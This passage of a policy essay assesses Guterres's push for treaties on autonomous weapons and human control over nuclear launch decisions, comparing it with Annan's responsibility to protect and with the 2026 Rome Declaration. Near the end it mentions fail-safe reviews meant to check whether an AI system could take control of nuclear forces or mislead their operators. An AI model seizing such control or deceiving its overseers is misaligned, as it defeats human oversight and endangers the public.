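Guterres's campaign against autonomous weapons is a fairer test of his own influence, because he put much more effort into it. In the *New Agenda for Peace*, he asked states to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026, though some news reports describe that year as his deadline for starting negotiations.

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. They made some progress in 2026. On 4 September the group of government experts adopted by consensus a report on three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had to draft elements of an instrument, which the UN General Assembly had asked to be ready "with a view to future negotiations". By August more than 70 states, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, had said they were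 ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

When the parties met for a review conference in November, Guterres sent a video message urging them to move towards negotiating binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening formal negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

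On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which leaves open whether it will be binding.

As of December 2026, there is no treaty and no mandate to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the campaigner Beatrice Fihn, who thought the parties were "pushing the can down the road". Nakamitsu has a point, because the group could previously only draft elements of an instrument and can now work on the instrument itself. But the same three governments could block that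 instrument in 2028.

Guterres influenced how people judged the talks on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Nakamitsu compared the result with Guterres's goal of concluding a treaty by the end of 2026. Journalists also measured the outcome against his deadline. The deadline gave him influence over the agenda, which his nuclear call lacks because he never attached a date to it.

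The Secretary-General had much less success in spreading the demand. Some 90 states already wanted a legal instrument in July 2023, and around 100 wanted binding rules in 2026. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the growth looks slow. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that a cascade rarely starts before one-third of states have adopted a norm, though they did not say that it always starts then. Ninety states are nearly half of the UN's members, and the leading military powers have not followed.

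In 1997, governments that wanted to ban landmines left the consensus talks and wrote a treaty among themselves. It spread widely even though the United States refused to join. Willing states could do the same for autonomous weapons, and the treaty would restrict many of them because they could otherwise buy or build such weapons. The same approach would not work for nuclear launch decisions, because a treaty among states without nuclear weapons would not restrict any of its members.

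### An idea that major powers accepted

The principle of the responsibility to protect shows what a Secretary-General can achieve in better conditions. After the genocide in Rwanda and the massacre at Srebrenica, Annan asked governments in 1999 and 2000 how the world should respond to such crimes if intervention was an unacceptable attack on sovereignty. Canada set up an international commission to answer him, and in 2001 it proposed that every state has a responsibility to protect its people, and that other states must step in if it fails.

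Annan did a great deal to spread the phrase, though he hadn't originated it. A high-level panel he had appointed endorsed the idea in 2004. He then included it in *In Larger Freedom*, his March 2005 report to states, and world leaders adopted it by consensus at a summit that September. The Security Council reaffirmed it in a resolution the following April. All five permanent members had accepted a new standard within five years of the commission's report.

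Annan valued such panels because eminent people from different countries agree more easily as individuals than as officials, and their names give credibility to an idea that "might otherwise have appeared utopian or fanciful". He could then present the idea with more authority than if it were his alone. He also included the responsibility to protect in the document that governments would use to prepare for their summit, whereas Guterres left his nuclear principle out of the equivalent document and announced it in a speech.

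Annan probably succeeded less because of procedure than because the leaders changed the commission's idea in a way that protected the strongest states. They agreed to take collective action through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", so each permanent member could veto any use of force under the new standard. American negotiators also made sure the text created no legal duty to intervene. In practice the standard was about how weaker governments treat their own people, while Guterres's call is about the major powers' own nuclear forces.

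Governments also needed Annan's idea more than they needed Guterres's. In 2005 they had not agreed how to respond to mass atrocities, and many were embarrassed by what had happened in the 1990s. On nuclear launch decisions, the three Western powers already had their own wording, so they could endorse human control without using the Secretary-General's words or accepting a UN process.

Even Annan's success had a limited effect on how states acted. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. Both later complained that NATO had used the mandate to overthrow the government, and they vetoed several resolutions on Syria. They stopped the standard they had accepted in 2005 from being applied where it mattered to them, without renouncing it.

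### Do states only promise what they already do?

Sceptics think the call has achieved nothing because governments endorse only what suits them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than what the states would have done anyway. By this reasoning, a leader who keeps the launch decision for himself does so to protect his own power, and would do so without the UN's call.

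Sceptics can also point to how nuclear-armed states respond when an outside body asks for more. At the Security Council debate of September 2025, where Guterres repeated the call, the American delegate Michael Kratsios said that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Kratsios, the President's assistant for science and technology (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*), was talking about AI in general. But a month later, when the First Committee voted on the demand for human control over nuclear command, none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it.

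The more favourable view is that a promise can matter even if a government gives up nothing by making it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that one can recognise a norm by the way governments justify themselves. The United States explained at length why it had to keep using landmines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if it had not recognised the emerging norm against them. Something similar may be happening with launch decisions. Russia voted against resolution 80/23, but five months later it volunteered that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. No nuclear-armed government has publicly defended letting a machine decide.

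A norm is a belief about what states ought to do, but the commander of Russia's missile forces gave a mainly practical reason for keeping humans in charge. He might therefore change his mind if the technology improved.

Repeating a promise makes breaking it more politically damaging only if somebody notices the breach. Since outsiders cannot check launch procedures, a state that secretly automated them would probably avoid criticism. A state that automated them openly would face criticism, but it might have a reason to be open, because automatic retaliation deters an enemy best if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its semi-automatic Perimeter system secret. A public standard could make an automated system less attractive to a state that wanted to reveal it.

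Guterres made the standard harder to enforce by changing its wording, because anyone accusing a government of breaking it would first have to choose a version. The statement by Xi and Biden is a better basis for such an accusation because it has one wording and the two leaders affirmed it themselves.

On the present evidence, the sceptics explain the existing promises better, since every government that gave a reason described what it was already doing. The favourable view is mainly a prediction about what would happen if a government wanted to automate the decision, and no government has openly tried to. A better test would be a promise that required a government to give something up, such as by cancelling a planned system or letting outsiders review one.

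### Scientists, a pope and other promoters

Others besides Guterres have asked for human control. On 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders adopted the Rome Declaration, on AI and nuclear weapons. Pugwash, a long-standing network of scientists, helped organise the meeting and describes it in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. The participants spent two days in panels and working groups on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, and drew on *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. They repeatedly discussed how to define meaningful human control.

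They asked for more than Guterres usually did. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), they called for meaningful human control, more time for leaders to decide, better crisis communications and a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command. Each government could argue that its own use of AI was not "reckless". But a treaty would bind the states that joined it, and Guterres had asked for one only on autonomous weapons.

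The laureates and the Pope don't depend on governments for a budget or a second term, so they can criticise nuclear-armed states more freely than a Secretary-General can. They also reach scientists, AI companies and churchgoers who don't follow the Security Council. But they can't put a proposal before the General Assembly, and someone else has to turn their principles into a text diplomats can negotiate. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, expects treaty talks to take time and suggests that the five nuclear-weapon States use their existing meetings to agree on a common agenda for human control.

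The think tank also gives details that neither Guterres nor the Chinese–American statement provided. It argues that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions, and have the time and authority to disregard it. A government could adopt these conditions without waiting for others.

One of the Rome proposals has already had some success in the United States. The participants asked governments to conduct "fail-safe reviews", which check whether a person or an AI system could take control of nuclear forces or mislead the people who run them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group co-founded by former senator Sam Nunn, had campaigned for such a review for years, and Congress ordered one in its defence law for fiscal year 2022. Nunn had chaired the Senate's Armed Services Committee and knew the people who write that law. A Secretary-General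 has no comparable way to reach the legislators who can give orders to a nuclear command.
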